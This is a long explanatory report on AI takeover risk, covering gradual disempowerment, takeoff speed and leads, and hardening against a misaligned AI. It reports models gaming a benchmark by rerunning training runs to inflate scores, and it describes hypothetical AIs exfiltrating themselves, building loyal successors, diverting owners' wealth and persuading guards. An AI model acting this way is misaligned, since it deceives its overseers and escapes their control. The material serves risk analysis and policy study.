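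People already have this problem when schools teach to the test or police forces reclassify crimes to improve their statistics. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* argues that Christiano's story is worse than the familiar one only if the gap between pursuing measurable goals and pursuing vague ones is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. The critic is not convinced that this is likely enough to worry about. Kapoor and colleagues describe a gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended work, which is some evidence for the assumption. Journalists, auditors and courts can still catch a misleading statistic if they have a source of information other than the system that produced it.

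### Companies with nobody in charge

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, told a story about automated companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software that recommends business decisions becomes so good that it replaces most managers, and companies that don't use it lose business. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster, and eventually they can mine, build and manufacture without outside help. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can easily show a court that they have done harm. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, everyone depends on the companies, which go on producing until they use up the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need.

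Critch tells the story three ways, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks keep up. Each version ends the same way because competition drives it. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Similarly, if one company were shut down or one AI were aligned, a competitor would fill the gap. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make each AI care about people.

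Critch's story is weakest in its treatment of the companies' owners. AI loyal to a company's shareholders could automate just as much and still pay them the profits, and it would have reason to preserve the oxygen they need to live. The real goals of Critch's companies are instead opaque products of training for productive business, so the story requires at least some misalignment, though the AIs need not plot against people.

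### How a government could hand over its work

Loss of control could begin with procurement, in a country whose AI systems are competent and whose officials want to do a good job. At first, an AI ranks the bids for school furniture, and an official signs the contract. Prices and bribery fall, so parliament lets the AI sign contracts worth up to $50,000, and later up to $5 million. Suppliers switch to AI negotiators because they win more business that way. After a few years, the negotiations are too fast and complicated for a human buyer to follow.

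The police use an AI to plan patrols, then to handle complaints, and then to choose which cases detectives investigate. Reported crime falls. The finance ministry has an AI draft the budget. Parliament may amend every line, but the AI's forecasts are usually right, and lenders charge the government higher interest when the budget departs from those forecasts. Eventually parliament votes on the draft as a whole.

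| Task | Why officials delegate it | What people gradually lose |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Lower prices and fewer bribes | Staff who know how to buy things, and suppliers who deal with people |
| Policing | Faster responses and fewer reported crimes | Independent knowledge of crime, and officers who could refuse an unjust order |
| Budgeting | Better forecasts and cheaper loans | The ability to draft a workable alternative |

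The changes also reinforce one another. Departments that have automated look efficient, so the budget AI gives them more money, while departments that still employ people look expensive and shrink. If a minister later wants human police officers back, the procurement AI estimates a very high price for training them and the budget AI finds no money for it, and both may be right.

Parliament approved every step, and the courts could have struck down any of them. A security team would see authorized software using valid credentials. A personal AI that checked the government's claims for deception would find them true. Each decision might also be right when considered alone, since refusing the first would have meant paying more for school desks and tolerating more bribery.

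Such a country could be pleasant to live in for a long time. The danger comes when people want something the systems don't provide, such as keeping a valley that the budget AI has assigned to data centers. They could still elect a government that promised to save the valley, but that government would have to act through systems that its staff no longer understood and couldn't replace.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this loss of control from ordinary delegation, in which people keep ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Disempowerment becomes an existential danger only if people permanently lose both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back.

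### Which d/acc tools would help

Air filters and verified code don't help when people lose control without an attack, but some of the other technologies in *d/acc* might, because they preserve some ability to say no. Solar panels and batteries let a town keep its clinic and water pumps running during a dispute with a supplier. Open-source tools let it change suppliers or repair a system that its maker has abandoned.

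Others help groups make decisions. On Pol.is, people vote on one another's short statements, and the software shows which ones have support across opposing camps. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the prices serve as estimates of their likelihood. Citizens could use either to challenge an official forecast. But a market can pay out only on something measurable, so it would not solve Christiano's problem.

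Buterin's recent invention, deep funding, comes closest to an alternative for the budget in the example. It divides money among projects that benefit many people but have no obvious way to charge for it. Jurors answer a small random sample of questions about which of two projects contributed more to some result. Anyone can enter an AI model that answers the remaining questions, and the system combines the models to match the jurors' answers as closely as possible. Buterin chose small comparisons because people are bad at answering large questions. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 whether the money would save 2,000 birds or 200,000.

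Deep funding delegates most of the work to AI while human jurors keep setting the standard, and no single AI writes the draft. It works only as well as the jurors can judge, so models that had learned to impress them would do well even if the projects were poor. Parliament would also have to follow the result.

None of these tools restores the bargaining power that people lose when nobody needs their labor. Owning part of the automated economy would do more, but home batteries won't change who owns it, and the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine tenths of the country's stocks. Spreading ownership widely would probably require taxes or a public fund that pays everyone a dividend, and creating either usually takes a strong central government.

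### Whether decentralization makes it worse

Buterin concedes in *d/acc* that decentralizing AI without favoring defense is no good answer to the risk that humans as a whole lose power to AIs. Favoring defense doesn't address that risk either if there is no attack to defend against. He objects to slowing technology down because whoever cheats gets ahead. By the same reasoning, a town, company or country that refused to automate its decisions would fall behind those that automated theirs.

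In one version of Critch's story, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract those companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries have to relax theirs too or lose influence. A world with many independent governments and companies therefore has more competitors who might refuse to cooperate, and is less likely to adopt a rule that binds them all.

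Putting one authority in charge would reduce that pressure, but the authority might automate anyway for its own convenience, and people would have nowhere else to go. Variety also lets people compare results. If one city kept human officers to hear complaints against the police and uncovered abuses that other cities had missed, the others could copy it and perhaps hire its officers to train theirs.

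The effect depends on what people decentralize. Spreading ownership, votes and practical skills among more people gives more of them the means to object to handing control to AI, but splitting an industry among more competitors leaves each of them less room to keep people in charge if doing so costs money. Minimum rules that apply to every competitor can ease that pressure while leaving ownership, votes and skills widely spread. Laws against child labor worked partly because they also applied to a factory's competitors, and a law requiring every police force to keep human complaints officers would work the same way. Rules between countries would require a treaty. Without such rules, d/acc would more likely speed up the handover than slow it down, even though some of its tools would make it easier to reverse.

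### Why it might not happen

Tom Davidson makes the most thorough case against Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they would still receive the income from an automated economy by default because they own the companies, land and machines. AI could invest that income for them, and governments could tax any money AIs earned for themselves. People with money would also still decide which films, news and ideas to pay for.

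This holds only if the AIs that manage people's wealth serve them well. If the AIs diverted 2% of it each year to purposes the owners would reject, and the diverted wealth grew as fast as the rest, the owners would have half their original share after about 34 years. Davidson expects the owners would notice and fix the problem well before then, with the help of millions of AIs working on alignment. He suspects that moderate misalignment wouldn't last, because the AIs would be either aligned enough to help correct it or misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would lead back to the usual takeover scenario.

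Davidson also asks how the most powerful people could lose power. The United States, China and a few companies control the leading AI, and perhaps a few dozen people run these governments and companies. If alignment works, those people could ask a truthful AI whether their policies would make them lose power, and they would have strong reason to listen. They could also coordinate more easily than millions of people could. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

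A warning is less useful to someone who would lose too much by acting on it. Suppose two rival armies each have a loyal AI. One tells its AI to win, and the other tells its AI to win while keeping people in command. If human command slows decisions enough, the second army loses, even if its AI predicted this. The two sides could agree to keep people in command, and Davidson thinks such agreements would be fairly easy to reach among so few leaders with AI to help them. The record of arms control gives mixed support for that view.

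Even if his argument holds, leaders would be far better protected than everyone else. An AI can be perfectly loyal to a finance ministry without serving the public. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that even an obedient AI could do enormous damage, because the basic issue is how much power it confers. Davidson agrees that automation could leave most people powerless without anyone trying to seize control. Such a concentration of power would be a failure by d/acc's own standard.

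Davidson tried to construct the best case for total disempowerment and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller companies adapt the leaders' models. Customers prefer AI that gives them an advantage over other people, even if it uses some resources for its own goals. They adopt beliefs that justify this preference, such as that nobody should judge an AI's goals, and they stop buying AI that tells them unwelcome truths. A shrinking minority keeps its wealth and judgment.

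Voters and laws might correct the course earlier. Because the process is slow, people would have several elections to react, and they would learn more about the problem as it developed. People have reversed large handovers before. In 2010, Paris took its water supply back from private companies after 25 years. But the city could take over many of the companies' experienced workers, whereas a government that stopped using its AI after 25 years might find that no person had done the work for a generation. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether a society that had already become worse at judging information would recognize the problem.

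Organizations also tend to adopt technology slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues emphasize. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming technological progress continues without interruption. A financial crash, a scandal or a public backlash could interrupt it. A slow handover can have the same result as a fast one, so such delays would help only if people used them to keep their skills and write rules.

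### How much people have delegated so far

Governments have begun to move from AI that gives advice to AI that acts. In September 2026, a working group at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, wrote in *Governing with agentic AI* that nearly all member governments have adopted AI. The group's members, who work in several of those governments, think AI agents' abilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

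Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates wants to move half of its federal government's operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years. The cabinet approved the first services in May, along with training for 80,000 civil servants. In August, more than 100 officials met to begin deciding which tasks an agent may take on. The plan to move half is a target and doesn't show how much work agents already do.

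In the United States, a shortage of staff is one reason to delegate work to AI. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programs and security at the Department of Agriculture. He said that the department no longer had the resources to keep a person involved in every AI task, so AI would have to do the work and "report back to us". He wanted agents to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection favored keeping people involved. Rojas was giving an opinion at a conference, but his reasoning closely matches the example. An agency that has cut an official's job may give the work to an AI even if nobody there believes the AI has better judgment.

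Companies have gone further in procurement. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), their AI agents already negotiate with suppliers and close deals, while managers are still working out how much authority the software should have.

These reports show that people are delegating, but not that they are losing power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that most proposed measures mix up uses of AI that strengthen people with uses that weaken them. For example, a programmer whose AI writes all the code may have more control over the result than before. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly argues that deferring to an AI is harmless in itself, but disempowers individual users if it distorts their picture of reality or leads them to judge or act against their own values. The study also predicts that people will compete with teams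 of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone, so the early stages of disempowerment could look like ordinary progress at work.

### Signs that the process is under way, or reversible

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), proposes measuring who can decide by how small a decisive coalition can be and whether it includes people. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a question if they agree, whatever everyone else wants.

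Take a board of five that decides by majority, so any three members can settle a question. There are ten possible groups of three.

| Seats held by AI | Groups of three with only people | Groups of three that include an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a five-member committee decides by majority vote, and AIs replace some of its human members. Replacing one person removes six of the ten possible all-human majorities. With two AIs, the three remaining people must be unanimous to decide anything without an AI's vote. With three, the AIs can decide every question if they agree, and the two remaining people need at least one AI's vote to pass anything.

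The people on a board can also lose influence while holding all five seats. If an AI chooses which three of 40 bids they see, the first row of the table still describes their vote. Moon and Boudreaux therefore count AI control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose power, alongside removing people from decisions and giving AIs a say in them. In their model, the process ends when a single smallest coalition can decide everything. That coalition could consist of AIs or a few people, so the measure would also detect the concentration of power that Davidson expects.

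They recommend tracking these numbers over many years, because no single change may look alarming. They also recommend setting a minimum human role in government, military decisions and critical infrastructure. The military may need these measures most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority.

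Records of what AI agents decide would make some decisions easier to reverse. Aldane's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* reports that Estonia plans to give AI agents digital identities so it can track their decisions. An official who knows which agent rejected a thousand benefit claims can reopen them, but only with the authority to overrule the agent and enough staff to review the claims.

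Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The simplest test would be a yearly drill in which a government switched off AI in randomly chosen offices for a week and measured how much essential work people could do and how many mistakes they made. The government could also count how often ministers or legislators overruled an AI's recommendation, and check a year later whether their decisions had taken effect. If offices recovered quickly and the decisions held, even very heavy use of AI would still be reversible. If recovery took longer every year, or officials began to cancel the drills as too disruptive, the government would need to start retraining people while some still knew the work well enough to teach it.

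## How fast AI improves and how far ahead the leader gets

A government that has handed its work to AI needs years to retrain people to do it, and towns need years to fit air filters in their buildings. The time they have depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Whether anyone else has an AI strong enough to help them depends on the lead, the number of months the most capable AI project is ahead of the next. The same lead is a bigger advantage in a faster takeoff. Much of the dispute between Buterin and Kokotajlo is about the length of the takeoff and the size of the lead.

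### How a short lead becomes a large one

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival while AI improves ten times as fast as it used to. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it once made in 30:

lead in progress = lead in months × speed-up

| Lead | Progress at the old pace | At twice the old pace | At ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
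| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |

About two and a half years separate GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, from the best public models of November 2026. If the rival speeds up in the same way, it still reaches the leader's present level three months later, but until then nobody else can match the leader's abilities.

Much smaller gaps have already mattered in hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the Zero Energy network, but GPT-6.2 Astra, which came four months later, always did.

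This arithmetic helps explain why Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about the same six-month lead. If AI improves ten times faster than before, the six-month lead that worried Kokotajlo equals five years of progress at the old pace. Even the three-month lead that would have made him more hopeful equals two and a half years.

Davidson's argument relied on new physical infrastructure taking years to build. The leader might have five years of extra knowledge, but it would have had only six months to build factories. If it needed two years to build a robot army, the runner-up would reach the leader's current level 18 months before the army was ready. The runner-up would have no such margin against a hacking attack. The leader could also use its six months to stop the runner-up from catching up, for instance by buying it.

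Kokotajlo expected that aligning an AI would delay a company by more than three months. Whether it would depends on how much AI speeds up safety research. Suppose aligning a model takes a year of work at the old human pace. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the delay is about five weeks. If AI makes it only three times as fast, the delay is four months. In those four months, a careless rival improving at ten times the old pace would make progress that used to take 40 months.

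The LessWrong post *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* gives a reason to expect something like the second case. Research that makes AI more capable is easier to specify and check than alignment research, so AI will probably speed it up first. Checking alignment research is hard because skilled people have to spend a long time telling good results from results that only look good. One commenter guessed that, for this reason, AI would make alignment research at most three times as fast.

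### Could better software be enough?

Buterin is optimistic partly because he expects AI to improve more slowly. *My response to AI 2027* cites a trend from 2025 in which the length of the tasks AI could do by itself doubled about every seven months. If that continued, AI could work alone for the equivalent of a whole human career by the mid-2030s, or around 2030 if the doubling time halved.

AI progress could speed up sharply if AI took over AI research. New chips and data centers take months or years to build, so the fastest improvements would come from software, meaning better algorithms and training data used with existing chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for a software intelligence explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). Once AI does all the research, better software means more and better researchers, who improve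 the software again, although good ideas also get harder to find.

The outcome depends on a number they call r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If research speeds up in proportion to the software, then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient. The table assumes that the first one takes six months.

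| r | How long the tenth doubling takes | How long all ten take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | More than 2 years | About 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | About 2 months | About 3 years |
| 2 | About 8 days | Less than 2 years |

A fairly small difference in r separates a process that slows down from one that keeps accelerating. Eth and Davidson thought r was probably above 1, though the historical data are thin. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that such an explosion had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of fitting more than ten. They therefore see a tenfold speed-up lasting a year as a serious possibility, but don't expect it.

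*Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* adds that a single training run with a better algorithm might produce superhuman AI, as happened within days in Go. The comparison is weak because a Go program can play millions of games against itself, where each game takes little compute and the winner is clear as soon as it ends. A company has to train an AI with a new training method to find out whether the method works.

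### Chips, experiments and data

The main objection to Eth and Davidson is that this need for experiments would limit even a million AI researchers, because they would still share the same data centers and running them would use up chips. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate from AI companies' past spending whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. They found that extra researchers can do so easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in a version that accounts for the growing size of the most important experiments. Davidson thinks AI researchers could get around part of the shortage by running smaller and better-chosen experiments.

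*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists other possible bottlenecks, including data that researchers can get only from real-world experiments, and bottlenecks that nobody has noticed because they aren't yet holding anything up. It is reasonable to expect unnoticed bottlenecks, since speeding up one part of a process usually exposes the next slowest part, but this doesn't show how much time defenders would gain.

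### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether a speed-up has begun comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From August to October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on released and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

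The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Progress on that index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from AI.

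Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise a steady pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's tests are also running out of questions that its models can't answer, which makes further gains hard to measure.

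Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. AI progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each normally supplies half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.
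2. Software progress depends on both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no extra compute for experiments, the researchers have to get 3², or nine, times as much done.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the researchers need still more help to keep up the pace.

Cotra guessed that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, allowing for uncertainty about each step of the estimate. Employees' informal estimates averaged about twelve times.

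Both sides can use this result. If AI already helps researchers this much, more capable AI will help them more, and Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her model, a tenfold increase in researchers' output only doubles the rate of progress, because compute limits the rest. By the same model, making progress ten times as fast would require software to improve 19 times as fast and researchers to get about 360 times as much done. That is far more than a tenfold increase in output, though millions of AI researchers might manage it.

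Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Bot Mutiny adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

Warnings also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, four months later. At twice the old pace, AI would improve as much in those four months as it used to in eight.

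### Tests of whether AI can invent

An explosion like Eth and Davidson's requires AI to do all the research, including inventing new methods. The research organization Epoch AI tested a small part of this (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on AI chips and asked each to invent a better way to train a model. Epoch compared the results with a method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. People had published that method recently, and neither model had seen it.

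Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method made training much slower. It achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for the slowdown. Sol also seems to have copied existing methods. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, though their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Two newer models, which had probably learned about the published method in training, still did not fully match it.

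The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions without help but made no substantial progress toward answering them.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because METR estimated how fast people work with AI, while Epoch tested AI alone. A company could double its pace by having AI write code, watch training runs and try out many human ideas, even if the AI had few good ideas of its own. Epoch's result is evidence that a full software explosion had not begun by October, but it covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

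High scores don't guarantee good work outside research either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index.

### What the public rankings miss

Leads on public rankings are short. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from the previous best of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That five-point lead equaled about four months of progress at the rate Epoch estimated in September, when the top score was rising about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record by November 17.

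OpenAI must have had a comparable model nearly ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, because it could not have made up four months of progress in eight days. The public gap mostly reflected release dates, so the real lead may have been close to zero. It may also have been larger than the rankings ever showed, if either company was holding back a much better model.

A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics tests but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 at the time and later raised it to 169, so gaps of a few points are partly noise. The lead that matters to defenders is in the field where the attack comes, and the overall leader may not hold it.

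Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think the companies can safely release them. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies also run their AIs with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do, so they could do much more even with the same model.

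Open-weight models are further behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the best one scored about as well on cybersecurity as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models can still do damage. Bogaart and her colleagues describe how one, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

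The best open-weight models come from China, which has much less compute than the United States. Epoch estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. New capacity doubles about every nine months, so this sevenfold gap represents about two years of growth. Chinese models have nevertheless stayed only months behind American ones, probably in part because ideas spread more easily than chips.

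Once AI does the research, an advantage in chips could turn into a growing lead, between companies as well as between countries. In Cotra's simple model, a project with seven times its rival's compute but equally good human researchers makes software progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is the square root of seven. If AIs replace the human researchers, the extra chips also provide seven times as many researchers, and the project progresses seven times as fast.

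### Why defenders may be further behind than they look

A hospital or power company usually has to defend itself with AI models it can buy or download. Its lag behind the leading developer is the sum of delays at several stages.

Suppose a power company uses the best open-weight model, which is six months behind the best public one. The leading AI company has been using a stronger model privately for three months, and the power company needs three more months to install and test its defenses. The power company is then a year behind the possible attacker, even though public rankings show several AI companies tied for first. If AI progress speeds up to two or ten times its old pace, that one-year gap equals two or ten years of progress at the old pace.

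Some defenders could use AI models before they are released. A government might persuade the second-best AI company to lend it one, and programs such as Project Glasswing already give selected organizations early access. But people have had the least time to test these models for misalignment.

The lag matters less for defenses that don't have to keep up with the attacker. An air filter or a correct proof doesn't get worse when somebody trains a better model. The lag matters most for defenses that have to recognize new tricks, such as software that looks for intruders or warns officials about manipulation.

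### Which replies survive

Takeoff speed and lead together give four cases. A fast takeoff here means one that lasts less than a year.

| | One project far ahead | Several projects close together |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | People have time to install defenses, but no comparable AI to help. AI stays a tool only if the leader's owners or the law insist on it. A pause has one main target. | Everyone's defenses can improve. Rival AIs can check one another if at least one is aligned and the others don't collude. Governments have time to agree on a pause or on rules that favor tools, but more parties have to accept them. |
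| **Fast takeoff** | Only defenses already in place help, and they may only delay the AI. A pause works if the switch is already in the chips and somebody uses it very early. | Rival AIs can check one another if the gaps between them are days or weeks. New physical defenses come too late, and people steering tools can't keep up. A pause has to stop every project at once. |

Buterin's reply is strongest when other people have both the time and the AI to build the defenses he describes (upper right). He largely accepts Kokotajlo's objection when they have little of either (lower left), which is where that objection is strongest.

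Of the four replies, only the standby pause could still stop the AI in the lower left, though stockpiled chips would leave even less time to use the pause. A single project is easier to stop than several, but its owners would have the most to lose by stopping.

The evidence from late 2026 fits the upper right best. Progress at one leading company has roughly doubled in speed, and several companies seem to be close together. But the world could move to the lower left even if the time gaps between companies stayed the same. If companies stayed one month apart while the speed-up grew from twofold to tenfold, the leader's advantage would grow from two months of progress at the original pace to ten. A merger, or an AI that helped its own company more than public models helped everyone else, would widen the lead further.

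### Measuring the speed and the gap

An assessment like METR's, repeated every few months at every leading company, would show governments whether the speed-up is growing before it becomes obvious. Officials would need to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted, even if rival companies could not. A speed-up that stayed near two while AI kept improving would support those who expect bottlenecks, while a rise to three and then five would support Eth and Davidson.

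Companies could also measure how much the main bottleneck, compute for experiments, limits progress by giving research teams the same AI but different amounts of compute. If a team with a tenth of another's compute made nearly as much progress, scarce chips would not slow an intelligence explosion much, but if it made only a tenth as much, they would slow it a lot.

To measure leads, inspectors would have to test each company's strongest unreleased model on the same day, scoring hacking, biology, persuasion and AI research separately. They could then record how long it takes an ordinary hospital or power company to get an equally strong defensive tool. They could also record how long safety work delays each model, to test Kokotajlo's claim that alignment takes more than three months. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is an initial data point, though nobody knows whether that will be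 enough to align its next model.

All of these measurements depend on tests that are still hard enough to challenge the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Contests between models could help, because they have no maximum score. Inspectors could have one company's model attack a network while another company's model defends it, then swap them. If a model six months behind its opponent still held its own, Davidson would be right that a six-month lag is tolerable, at least in cybersecurity. If models began to lose when they were only three months behind, defenders would need access to models much closer to the frontier than the ones they have now.

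## Does hardening buy useful time?

Hardening might be worthwhile even if a superintelligence would eventually get past every filter, proof and adviser that people could put in its way. It could slow a takeover down, and people could use the extra time to stop it if they respond quickly enough.

### When a delay is long enough

A delay during an attack helps only if:

time the takeover takes − time until people detect it > time an effective response takes

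Suppose people detect a takeover attempt two weeks after it begins and need six weeks to respond. The takeover would take three weeks in a soft world, with today's buildings and computers, and ten weeks in a hardened one.

| | Soft world | Hardened world |
|---|---|---|
| Time left after detection | 1 week | 8 weeks |
| Six-week response | Five weeks too late | Finishes with two weeks to spare |
| Twelve-week response | Eleven weeks too late | Four weeks too late |

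The seven extra weeks save people who can respond in six weeks, but not people who need twelve. Hardening would save the slower group only if it lengthened the takeover to more than 14 weeks, or if the group cut its response time by more than four weeks.

Real responses can easily be this slow. The PHP fixes came out ten weeks after Calif reported the flaws, which would have been too late for the eight-week window. Finding out who is responsible also takes time. The players in RAND's exercise wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If they needed three of the eight weeks to settle who was responsible, only five would remain for a six-week response.

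Some attacks may have no effective response, however much time defenders have. None of the emergency measures that Vermeer examined is reliable against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, so slowing such an AI would help only if people invented a better tool in the meantime. Extra time is also useful only if people notice that something is wrong, and the leaders in *AI 2027* trust the AI until it attacks.

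Besides slowing an attack, hardening might stop weaker misaligned AIs that come first, force a strong one to wait or act where people can see it, or deter it from attacking at all.

### Weaker AIs that act first

The first misaligned AI that tries to take over may be far from superintelligent. *AI 2027*'s Agent-4 can be patient because it designs a successor loyal to itself. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an AI that is doing its developer's research and can't be sure that the next system will share its goals. It decides that designing a loyal successor is too risky, so it secretly copies itself onto the internet.

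Hardening could defeat a misaligned AI outright if the AI is only near human level, and this is probably the best reason to do it. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, thinks restricting what AIs can do is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to greatly improve humanity's defenses and alignment research, but too weak to disempower humanity given its countermeasures. Better countermeasures would widen that range, so people could safely use somewhat more capable AIs.

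Fist, Khan and colleagues make a similar argument about governments in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think resilience could raise the level of AI capability at which anyone has to slow development. They say the US government might not have restricted Claude Fable after its release if the world's code had been highly secure at the start of 2026.

The range would soon narrow without further work. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. If a defense made a successful attack require four times as much ability, AI would need two doublings, or about ten months, to catch up. This estimate is crude because nobody measures defenses on the same scale as hacking ability, but it suggests that a single round of hardening gives defenders months, which they could use for a second round.

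### Making a strong AI wait or show itself

Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* suggests that safeguards based on physics and mathematics might "deny, delay, and expose" even a superintelligence. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. Alice and Bob add protections as the example gives AIvan more abilities, up to inventing new physics. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray signals and switch to encryption that resists quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, every message of that length is equally plausible, so intelligence alone can't recover the right one.

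AIvan can still try to get the key from a person, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater would require several people to agree before anyone can use it. If AIvan had a 90% chance of persuading each of four guards, and the chances were independent, it would persuade all four about 66% of the time. Otherwise, at least one guard would refuse and could raise the alarm. These are poor odds for protecting a secret, but a roughly one-in-three chance of exposure could matter a great deal to an AI that depends on people's trust. The chances would not be independent if one argument worked on everybody.

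*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* criticizes their proposal for relying on measures that people have already defeated. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. The critique also doubts that anyone could surround all the world's weapons, water supplies, power plants and self-driving cars with layers of careful guards. Doing so might take years, too long in a fast takeoff, and few leaders are worried enough to begin. An AI could also use a weapon based on undiscovered science.

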